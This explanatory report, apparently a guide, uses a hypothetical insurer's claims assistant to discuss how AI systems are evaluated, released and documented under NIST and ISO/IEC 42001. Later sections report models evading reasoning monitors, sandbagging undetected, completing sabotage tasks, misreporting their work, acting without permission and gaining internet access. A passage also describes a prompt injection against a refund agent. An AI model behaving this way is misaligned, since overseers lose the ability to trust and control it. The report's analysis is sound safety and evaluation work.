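Expert grading is quicker than a trial. An organisation gives a model tasks from its own work and judges the results as it would an employee's. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score is the share of Epoch's requirements that the work met, and 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

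Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An experienced reviewer would have to trace such a mistake to the set-up and repeat the experiment, so 65% of the requirements may represent much less than 65% of the labour.

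Epoch also publishes a Capabilities Index that combines many benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, so the two models were close there as well as on the work tasks. For the next versions, Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. A buyer with work like Epoch's would have missed this large difference by looking only at the index. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task.

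The gap may differ elsewhere, because the tasks come from one employer and there are so few that one or two could noticeably change an average. Human graders also have their own tastes, but models may not be suitable replacements, because in the November test they ranked their own output above better human work.

The insurer could test the assistant's drafts by mixing them with letters that handlers wrote and removing anything that reveals the author. Experienced handlers would then mark each letter as ready to send, in need of editing, or in need of a complete rewrite. This would show how the drafts compare with current practice, but not how carefully handlers will check them when tired and busy.

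### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests AI systems with users, without the expense of a randomised trial. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its first pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven chatbots for up to three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a journey. These harmless tasks stand in for riskier ones. A chatbot that reveals the end of a series has failed to withhold information, and the same weakness could expose private data.

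NIST (2025) published the results in November 2025 as AI 700-2. The pilot had three levels of testing:

- In model testing, each application received a fixed list of prompts: three about television, eight about meals or five about travel.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails, the rules on what it must withhold and what it must provide.
- In field testing, people pursued an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip, and chatted until they had what they needed.

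Annotators then answered set questions about the recorded conversations, and participants in red teaming and field testing filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and combined them step by step in what it calls a measurement tree. The scores for red teaming and field testing are each the average of the annotators' and participants' scores, while the score for model testing comes from annotators alone. In each published example, the overall score equals the highest of these three scores.

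| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good result with friendly users can't offset a bad one elsewhere. But the overall score is hard to interpret alone, since it comes from a different level for each application.

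The fixed prompts predicted the field results poorly. They made applications A and B look less risky than they were with ordinary users, and C look much riskier. The levels used different questions, which could explain part of the difference. But each gap keeps the same direction when we average only the five annotator questions that appear at every level, which gives field scores of 2.1 for A, 2.9 for B and 2.8 for C.

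These examples come from a pilot, and NIST warns against using them to compare the applications because each had a different task. *Branching Out* (2025), which explains the measurement trees, adds that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. With only three prompts about television, a single odd answer could change the result considerably. ARIA's field test is still a test in which people follow instructions, and the pilot didn't compare its scores with failures after release.

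Failures can be hard to recognise. The annotators examined 508 conversations, some of them more than once. In the uncalibrated judgements on whether an application had broken a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. A smaller, calibrated set contains 49 yes answers and 218 no answers. Neither set gives a failure rate for everyday use, because in some conversations people were trying to cause failures. The insurer could use the same three levels by running past claims through the system, asking staff to try to extract another customer's data, and holding a trial week in the department.

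In March 2026, Schwartz and Waters, who had helped write ARIA's evaluation plan, proposed a larger version. Their paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Large panels would use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and describe how they used the tools, adapted them or gave up on them. FRAME would turn these accounts into regular indicators, such as how useful a system is and how much extra work it causes.

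The proposal calls for measuring differences between users, which a benchmark usually removes by fixing the prompts. It would also let organisations share the cost of testing without revealing their own data. Schwartz and Waters distinguish benchmark results from evidence about one setting, such as a pilot, and from evidence gathered across many organisations over time. They cite a workplace study in which generative AI led employees to take on more tasks and work in a more fragmented way instead of gaining free time.

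FRAME was still building its infrastructure when the paper was written, so its value has not yet been shown. Panel members who act as claims handlers for an hour also don't have real handlers' training or face their deadlines and angry callers. FRAME's indicators could help the insurer choose a product, but the insurer would still need to run its own trial week.

### Staged release

An organisation can limit the harm from a wrong prediction by releasing a system in stages. The assistant could first sort live claims with its results hidden from the handlers. This would test it on current claims and at real volumes, including the night after a storm. But it wouldn't show how handlers respond to its advice. One team could then use it for a month before the rest of the department does.

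Before each stage, the insurer should write down the failure rates it expects and the rates at which it would stop. If it expects handlers to rewrite 10% of drafts and they rewrite 30%, someone has to explain the difference before more handlers start using the system.

Results observed at one site may not hold at another. For example, Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital software, sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

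At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. When the researchers also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. A warning that late is of little use if doctors have already started treatment. Hospitals needed the model to predict sepsis, but it may have been poor at that and reasonably good at recognising sepsis once it had begun.

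The study covers one university's hospitals and a model that makes predictions from patient records, so its figures don't carry over to language models. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before the study appeared. A buyer who asks how a supplier defined success, and at what point it was measured, may find such a problem before release.

### Comparing predicted and observed failures

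To compare the assistant's performance in use with its 97% in the test, the insurer has to find the urgent claims the assistant missed. Complaints reveal only some of these and handlers' corrections reveal more, but a handler who trusts the assistant may approve its mistakes.

Suppose that in three months the assistant marks 300 claims as urgent and 4,700 as ordinary. Handlers confirm that 240 of the 300 are urgent, and customers complain about three emergencies it missed. From these figures, the assistant seems to have found 240 of 243 urgent claims, or 98.8%. The insurer then has independent handlers read a random 1,000 of the claims marked ordinary, and they find four urgent ones. That suggests about 19 among all 4,700, so the assistant found about 240 of 259, or 93%.

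But four is too few for the insurer to say that the test was wrong, because the 95% interval for the share of urgent claims found runs from roughly 83% to 98%. If handlers read all 4,700 and found exactly 19, chance would produce such a gap from the test result only about 2% of the time. The insurer would then look for a cause, such as a new kind of claim, a changed setting or a model that had recognised the test.

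### Why the number of uses matters

A count of the assistant's failures in use means little without a count of its uses. Suppose the insurer's northern office reports six disclosures of another claimant's data in 12,000 conversations, and its southern office reports two in 1,000. The southern office has fewer disclosures but a higher rate, at 2 per 1,000 conversations compared with 0.5. With so few disclosures, chance could still explain the difference in rates.

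*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to discuss the problem of treating compliance data as an evaluation. Companies that tested such cars in California had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving during a test. The state didn't intend these reports as a ranking. One company may test on quiet roads and another in a crowded city, so a lower rate can reflect easier driving. American crash reports have other weaknesses. Several reports may describe the same crash, and they don't include how far each company's cars drove.

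Comparing crashes per mile helps, but the driving conditions also have to match. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo cars' crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. Its conclusions depend on whether those estimates cover similar roads and places. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles.

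Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what has to be true before data from use can support a comparison. For the disclosures, the insurer could fill it in like this:

| What the contract covers | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Disclosures in drafts, as in R2; complaints alone would miss those that handlers caught |
| Opportunities to fail | Number of conversations with usable drafts |
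| Conditions of use | Channel, language, type of home and version of the assistant |
| How failures enter the record | Filter logs, handlers' reports and a random sample for review |
| Access and independence | Who counts the failures, and who outside the project can check the records |

The method of recording can affect the number of reported disclosures as much as the assistant's behaviour does. If the northern office introduces a better filter, its reported disclosures may rise while the true number falls. A random sample that reviewers check in the same way at both offices gives a fairer comparison.

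The paper argues for a position and reports no new measurements, so it doesn't show how often organisations make these mistakes or whether a contract prevents them. Its practical advice is still sound, because an insurer that logs only failures can't reconstruct the successful conversations later. The assistant should log every use from the first day, which also provides records for the monitoring and event-log controls in ISO/IEC 42001 (A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8).

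The organisation that runs a system usually has the best data on it but also has an interest in the result. Outsiders often can't calculate a failure rate without the operator's records, so Lin and colleagues want to keep operators involved. They recommend that operators disclose their definitions and methods and let independent reviewers check the analysis. When the insurer's supplier advertises a low failure rate from other customers, the insurer can ask how many times the system was used, under what conditions, and how the supplier found the failures.

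## How the results answer NIST MEASURE and ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2

The insurer keeps an evidence file that links each requirement to its test, result, uncertainty, version and release decision, so an auditor or a new manager can check one requirement without reading 3,000 transcripts. If each entry also lists the MEASURE item or ISO/IEC control it addresses, the insurer can use one set of tests for both frameworks.

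### The MEASURE items

NIST's *Measure*, part of the online companion to the framework, suggests actions for every item in the function. Ten of those items are the most directly relevant to the insurer's pre-release tests.

| Item | What it covers | The insurer's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choosing measures for the most serious risks first, and documenting what will go unmeasured | List of requirements and their tests, with an entry for R3 |
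| 1.2 | Checking regularly that the metrics still suit and existing controls work | Dated review of the metrics, with errors reported from use |
| 2.1 | Documenting test sets, metrics and tools | Run record for each test |
| 2.2 | Protecting people who take part, and making sure they are representative | Consent records; comparison of the test claims with all claims |
| 2.3 | Performance in conditions like those of deployment | Results by channel and season; list of differences between the test and the department |
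| 2.5 | Validity, reliability and the limits of both | R1 and R2 with their bounds; the labelling rules; known limits |
| 2.6 | Safety, including whether the system fails safely | Results of fault and overload tests |
| 2.7 | Security and resilience | Report on deliberate attacks by staff |
| 2.13 | Whether the tests themselves work | Checks on graders, contamination and cheating |
| 4.1 | Fitting the measurements to the setting, with advice from experts and users | Notes of interviews with handlers |

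The run record covers almost all of MEASURE 2.1. The insurer's reason for not using the F1 score also belongs under the first item, because NIST suggests recording metrics that the organisation considered and rejected.

MEASURE 2.3 concerns how closely the test resembled real use, while MEASURE 2.5 concerns whether a result is sound and how far it generalises. The 400 urgent claims partly answer 2.3, since real customers wrote them and sent them through the usual channels. But NIST warns that tests on stored data can only predict effects from an approximation of expected use, and recommends documenting the differences. For R2, these would include the invented customers, the follow-up letters that a language model wrote, and the absence of busy handlers. A trial week would remove some of these differences.

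MEASURE 2.2 covers both the clerks and handlers whom the insurer observes and the people whose data it uses. NIST suggests getting informed consent from anyone who provides data for testing. The customers behind the 400 claims wrote to get damage repaired, not to provide test data, so the insurer should take legal advice on reusing their letters and keep that advice on file. It can also compare these customers with its whole customer base, for example by region and age, to see whether the test leaves out some groups.

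R1 to R3 provide little evidence for MEASURE 2.6, because a good score on ordinary claims is weak evidence of what happens when something breaks. To test this, the engineers can switch off the search tool halfway through a run, or send a whole storm night's claims in an hour. Every claim that the assistant can't handle should then reach a handler's queue, as the specification requires. MEASURE 2.6 also covers response times, so the engineers should record how long those claims waited.

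R2 covers only ordinary conversations, so MEASURE 2.7 needs the separate report on staff who tried to extract data. A success rate is less informative for these attempts because an attacker will repeat whichever trick worked. Among other measures, NIST suggests the time it takes to get past the safeguards. R2 also helps answer MEASURE 2.10, on privacy risk.

The record for MEASURE 2.13 can change how much weight another result deserves. Suppose the engineers planted 40 disclosures in test drafts, and the search program and model judge together found all of them. This supports R2's result but doesn't prove that the two catch every disclosure. If they missed one in 20, the insurer would need about 3,150 clean conversations instead of 2,995 to support the same conclusion.

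Before release, the insurer can answer MEASURE 1.2 only in part. NIST wants organisations to assess the external validity of all their measurements, which requires comparing the test results with failures from actual use. For now, the file can include the date of the first review and the name of the person responsible.

### The life-cycle controls

Some commercial guides to ISO/IEC 42001 get the control numbers wrong, so it is worth checking them before filing records under the standard. Slides from Nemko, a testing and certification company, label verification and validation A.6.2.5, although it is A.6.2.4. The website ISO 42001 Consultant places a review before deployment under A.7.3, which is about acquiring data. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk*, which matches a Singaporean testing framework to the standard, gives the same numbers for these controls as NIST, except that NIST cites the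 guidance in Annex B, where B.6.2.4, for example, explains control A.6.2.4.

A.6.2.3 requires an organisation to document how it designed and developed the system, in line with its objectives and specification. For this control, the insurer records the exact configuration and the reasons for its main choices, such as why only a handler can send a reply.

A.6.2.4 requires the organisation to define and document its verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. The insurer's record consists of the test plan, which it wrote before the final run, and the results. According to the University of Edinburgh lecture slides *Interrelated standards*, such standards may be very lax or stringent depending on the application.

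These measures can include more than tests. A draft technical specification from ISO/IEC (2025), numbered 42119-3, describes three other approaches:

- Formal methods prove mathematically that a system has a certain property.
- Simulation tries out a system in an artificial environment, and the draft discusses it mainly for physical machines such as self-driving cars.
- Evaluation includes statistical analysis, benchmarking and checks on whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

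ISO/IEC present these as complements to testing and don't prescribe one approach for all systems. The insurer could use a formal method for the part of R3 that ordinary software handles, but the cases the language model handles still need test claims.

The draft also uses "evaluation" differently from NIST. In NIST's outline, testing is one kind of evaluation, but in the draft, evaluation belongs to a group of methods that excludes testing. A contract that requires "evaluation" should therefore define the term. Voting on the final draft ended in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October, so anyone who cites it should check its current status.

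The last three controls mostly concern the period after release, but the test results are useful for them too. A.6.2.6 covers operation, which includes at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. The test score gives the monitoring team a baseline, so they know that a drop from 97% to 90% needs investigating. A.6.2.7 covers technical documentation for each group that needs it. A handler may need one page on the assistant's known limits, while a regulator may want the whole evidence file. A.6.2.8 covers event logs, which the organisation must keep at least while the system is in use. During the tests, the engineers can check that the logs capture every conversation, including those without a fault.

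### Release criteria

A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and to make sure the system meets appropriate requirements before deployment. These requirements, also known as release criteria, can include verification and validation measures, performance targets, user tests and management approvals, according to a close paraphrase of the guidance by the British consultancy AvISO.

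For the claims assistant, the insurer might write:

- The frozen configuration meets R1, R2 and R3.
- In the fault and overload tests, every claim the assistant can't handle reaches a handler's queue.
- The handlers complete a trial week, and the share of drafts they rewrite stays below the limit in the plan.
- The manager responsible signs the release.

Each criterion has to be specific enough for the assistant to fail it. "Testing complete" would be useless as a criterion, since an assistant that missed half the urgent claims would still meet it.

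The guidance also tells organisations to consider whether they develop and deploy a system in different environments, and whether they deploy its components separately. Both apply to the insurer. The supplier hosts the model and the insurer runs the search tool, so either can change without the other. The deployment plan should list the versions that go live together, and an engineer should compare the live configuration with the tested one on release day.

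### What NIST's mapping leaves out

NIST based its table matching the two frameworks on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO/IEC (2023) put to a vote between 6 October and 1 December 2023. The life-cycle controls have the same numbers in the published standard, so the table is still usable, but an organisation that followed it mechanically could leave important gaps.

The table links seven of the ten MEASURE items above to the guidance on verification and validation. The exceptions are MEASURE 1.1, 2.3 and 2.7. NIST matches MEASURE 2.3, which concerns conditions like those of deployment, to data quality and to operation and monitoring. An insurer that used only these links might check its claims data, release the assistant and then monitor it, so the assistant would first be tested under heavy load during a storm, with real customers waiting. However, NIST's own suggestions for MEASURE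 2.3 include measuring systems in realistic conditions before deployment.

For MEASURE 2.7, which covers security, the table lists design documentation, roles and impact assessment, among other passages. The insurer could describe its safeguards thoroughly without asking anyone to attack them. The table maps MEASURE 1.1 to the clauses on planning and risk assessment, so the note that nobody tested R3 might end up in the risk register. A manager who read only the test results would then see R1 and R2 and could reasonably assume these were the only requirements.

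The specification has a similar problem. NIST matches B.6.2.2, the guidance on the specification, to MAP 1.4 on business value and to MAP 1.6, but to no MEASURE item. The insurer could therefore file a score of 97% as evidence of validity without comparing it with R1, which also requires 95% confidence.

The table also doesn't match MANAGE 1.1, which covers whether deployment should proceed, to B.6.2.5, the guidance on deployment. It lists verification and validation twice in that row, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. The table makes at least one clear mistake elsewhere, giving B.2.2, the guidance on AI policy, the title "Customers".

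A control still applies when a table of related passages omits it. The insurer can correct its own copy by adding five entries: B.6.2.2 beside MEASURE 2.5; B.6.2.4 beside MEASURE 1.1, 2.3 and 2.7; and B.6.2.5 beside MANAGE 1.1.

### Should the frameworks set a pass mark?

Neither framework sets a pass mark or names a test that a system must take. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, another set of lecture slides, says that the life-cycle controls set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined.

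There are good reasons for this freedom. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations of every size and type, which can match the level of control to the risk, according to its introduction as reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards. No single accuracy figure could suit both an insurer's post room and a hospital pharmacy, and a benchmark named in 2023 would probably be saturated by now. Standards for a particular field can be stricter, and according to the Edinburgh slides, they become more prescriptive as the field becomes more specialised.

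The drawback is that an organisation chooses both its own tests and the score needed to pass them. One insurer might require its assistant to find 95% of urgent claims and another only 80%. Both could hold a certificate, and their customers couldn't tell which had the stricter requirement. Managers under pressure to launch may also choose a figure they already know the system can reach. The only assurance in the standard's introduction is that an organisation that conforms can produce "evidence of its responsibility and accountability". That is evidence about how the organisation behaves, but customers also need the assistant to work.

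The case for letting organisations choose is convincing for figures and named tests, but much weaker for the form of the evidence. Any organisation could fix its threshold before testing, report a margin of uncertainty, and compare the threshold with the bound of that margin instead of the score alone. These rules would suit both a film recommender and a drug calculator. NIST suggests defining acceptable limits and calculating confidence intervals, but an organisation can ignore these suggestions and still say it follows the framework.

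### The completed evidence file

The insurer's file after the final run looks like this:

| Requirement | Test and version | Result and bound | Known distortions | Clause answered | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: finds at least 95% of urgent claims, with 95% confidence | Claim set 1.0, 400 urgent claims, one run | 388 found (97%); lower bound 94.5% | Several claims per incident, which the bound takes into account; recognition of the test not checked | MEASURE 2.3 in part, 2.5; A.6.2.4 | Not met; repeat with new claims, one per incident |
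| R2: discloses another claimant's data in at most 1 conversation in 1,000 | Conversation set 1.0, 2,995 conversations | No disclosures; upper bound 1 in 1,000 | Invented customers and simulated letters; graders found all 40 planted disclosures but may miss others | MEASURE 2.5, 2.10; A.6.2.4 | Met, for this configuration |
| R3: passes claims outside household cover to a person | Fixed claim set 1.0, not run | None | Unknown | MEASURE 1.1 | Not tested; run before release |

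R1 fails because the insurer's plan allowed for groups of five claims from the same incident, which lowers the bound below 95%. The assistant may well be good enough, but this test doesn't show it with the confidence R1 requires.

R3 has no result because the handlers were still settling some disputed labels in its set of test claims when the engineers ran the other tests. Recording this gap and the reason for it under MEASURE 1.1 does not replace the missing result. The release criteria require all three results, so the assistant can't go live on the basis of this file.

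### Which changes cancel which rows

Even a complete file describes only the configuration that the insurer tested. In *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), Srivastava (2026) proposes a method for deciding how long evidence stays valid and what happens to it when a system changes.

Each claim about a system gets one of four statuses: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. R2 is supported. R1 is unresolved because the assistant could either meet the target or fall slightly short, given the result. R3 is also unresolved because it has no result. Under Srivastava's rules, an organisation may not fully deploy a system while a claim with severe or irreversible consequences is unresolved, and a missed emergency could easily have such consequences.

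For each piece of evidence, the organisation records the configuration it came from, the date, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends and how strongly. When a component changes, the strength of the dependency and the size of the change determine what happens:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Cancel |
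| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can't support any new decision until someone repeats the test, but it can support an existing release until a set deadline. An approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on, so if R2's result expires in June, the approval expires by then too.

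The insurer might decide that R1's result depends critically on the model and the instructions, and less strongly on the search tool and policy wordings. R2's depends critically on the model, the instructions, the search tool and the filter for other customers' policy numbers, and only peripherally on the wordings. Some likely changes would then have these effects:

| Change | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
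| New generation of the model (major) | Cancel | Cancel |
| Revised instructions (minor) | Retest | Retest |
| Replacement search tool (major) | Retest | Cancel |
| Updated filter (minor) | No effect | Retest |
| New policy wordings in January (minor) | Review | No effect |

R3 has no result to cancel, but someone has to check the code again if the engineers edit the rule that diverts motor policies. Cancellation applies to failures as well as passes, so a new model would cancel both R1's failure and R2's pass, and the insurer couldn't keep only the pass.

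Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented agent that handles refunds. Hidden instructions in a retrieved note led the agent to attempt an oversized refund in 3 of 20 trials. After the developers added a separate check on the server, none of 60 forced attempts succeeded, which puts an upper bound of 6% on the success rate. A major change to the model would invalidate this evidence and require a retest of the protection for account data, but it would not affect a drill on detection speed, so the organisation would not have to repeat every test.

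All the figures in the example are invented, and Srivastava states that nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions. The method's weakest point is probably how it judges the size of a change. A supplier's minor update can still change a model's behaviour, so the insurer should treat any new model version as a major change until its own tests suggest otherwise. Many small patches can also add up to a large change. Srivastava's rules don't cover this, so each organisation has to set its own limit.

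The entries marked "no effect" are predictions and can be wrong. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, replayed three public sets of retail sales data through stock-planning systems, with and without certain additions. In 599 cases, a rule predicted that a limit on switching between forecasting models would make no difference, but when the researchers ran both versions, 19 of them took a different path inside the system. These differences didn't necessarily affect the final plan or its cost, but only a second run could reveal them. After a change it believes is harmless, the insurer could rerun a few hundred stored claims and compare the answers.

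Xu and colleagues mainly ask whether an addition deserves credit for an improvement. They check in turn whether the addition is present, has an opportunity to act, changes what the system does, and whether that change helps. One control was part of a successful combination but altered only 15 of 681 plans and brought no average benefit; the improvement came from combining forecasts. Another addition, which planned several periods ahead, lowered costs in several settings with long delivery times but raised them by 7.6% in one where capacity was tight.

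The figures come from stock planning, but the insurer can ask the same questions about its filter. Suppose the logs show that the filter removed another customer's policy number from drafts in four of the 2,995 conversations. Without the filter, the rate would have been about 1.3 disclosures per 1,000 conversations, above R2's limit. The system therefore passed because of the filter, and the insurer is right to list it as a critical dependency. If the filter had never been triggered, the pass would be evidence about the rest of the system but not about whether the filter works.

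The same applies to new tools. If the engineers add a weather lookup and rewrite the instructions in the same week, they can't tell from a better R1 score which change helped. They would have to run the assistant with and without the lookup, using the same instructions, and check how often the lookup changed a category and whether the new category was right. If the lookup helped only with storm claims, the insurer could switch it on for just those.

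## Release decisions, outside reviews and certification audits

R1 was not met and R3 was not tested, so the insurer's manager can easily decide to keep the assistant out of the claims department until the engineers repeat the tests. Until then, the clerks will keep sorting the post. Companies that develop models face harder decisions, because they have competitors and launch dates, and a new model is often better than the last one in some ways and worse in others.

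### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a known weakness on 3 September 2026 and shelved another model that month. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in most safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many serious cases of misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

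The results on monitoring were worse. OpenAI watches its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, but GPT-6 Astra had more control over that reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When tests pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI disclosed this, released the model and added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

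On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) gives the reasons, from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to continue without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

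This case shows that a commercial developer can give up a finished, more capable model because of test results. It doesn't show how often that happens, since a company may drop a model without telling anyone. It also doesn't show that the tests were right, because the public will never use GPT-6.1 Astra and so nobody can count the failures that the decision prevented. Other considerations may also have contributed. OpenAI expected its next models to be even more capable, which made this one easier to give up.

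The two decisions are hard to compare. OpenAI points out that GPT-6 Astra evaded its monitors largely when testers instructed it to, which may be a good reason to treat that weakness more leniently than everyday dishonesty. An outsider would need to know the limit for each measure, and when OpenAI set it, to judge whether the company applied one standard to both models. The insurer can avoid this argument by deciding, before it tests a new version of the assistant, how much worse that version may be on any single requirement.

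### Reviews before staff use and before release

A model can cause harm before it is released to customers. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes the controls that followed. The company separates research, use by its own staff and public release into stages, and reviews a model before it moves to the next one. Models now train without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

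The stages also produce different evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behaviour. Staff use supplies real tasks rather than invented ones, although engineers at an AI company ask for different things than the general public does. The insurer's equivalent of staff use is the trial week.

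### How a safety case argues from tests to a decision

At each of these reviews, someone has to explain why the results justify going ahead. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

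OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

The simplest safety case for an AI model argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. Suppose a company wants to show that a model can't break into well-protected computer systems by itself. The argument needs five steps:

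1. Experts work out how such an attack could happen and which abilities every route requires.
2. They choose test tasks that any model with those abilities would be able to solve.
3. Evaluators give the model good tools, good instructions and enough attempts to bring out what it can do.
4. The model fails the tasks by a margin that chance can't explain.
5. Nothing will add the missing ability while the approval lasts, such as further training or a better harness.

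If all five hold, the company can conclude that the model lacks the ability, without having to show that the model is well behaved or that its safeguards work. A reviewer can also challenge each step of the argument separately, which is difficult with a bare list of scores.

The numbers in the fourth step can support less than they seem to. If the model fails all 60 tasks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 4.9%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time. The company therefore has to test many more attempts or explain why an attacker couldn't make repeated attempts.

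The second step fails if the tasks are harder than the real attack in ways that don't matter to an attacker. For example, a model might fail every task because each one requires an elegant, documented program, when a clumsy one would do the damage. The third step fails if elicitation is weak or the model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected. This doesn't show that the model did so unprompted, but a safety case that relies on a similar model's low scores now has to include separate evidence that the model performed as well as it could.

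Even a sound argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability fails once the model gains that ability. GPT-6 Astra reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to rely on safeguards, isolation, monitoring and the model's alignment. These are harder to establish than a lack of ability, because an attacker needs only one way round a safeguard, and a test of good behaviour is less convincing if the model recognises that it is being tested.

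Safety cases are also prone to bias, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. The British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with some thirty years of service was safe. A company can reduce this risk by paying someone to look for flaws in the safety case's argument, preferably someone who gains nothing from the launch.

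### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has done this for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice, that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if some had, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

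Some of the claims have supporting claims. Anthropic supports its claim that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the specific training these models received, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each line on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose two checks would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If their errors are independent, both miss it one time in 25. But if both fail because the model recognises tests, they could still both miss it one time in five. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden capabilities, than it believes.

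*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assesses this argument. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's account of the evidence. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

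Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

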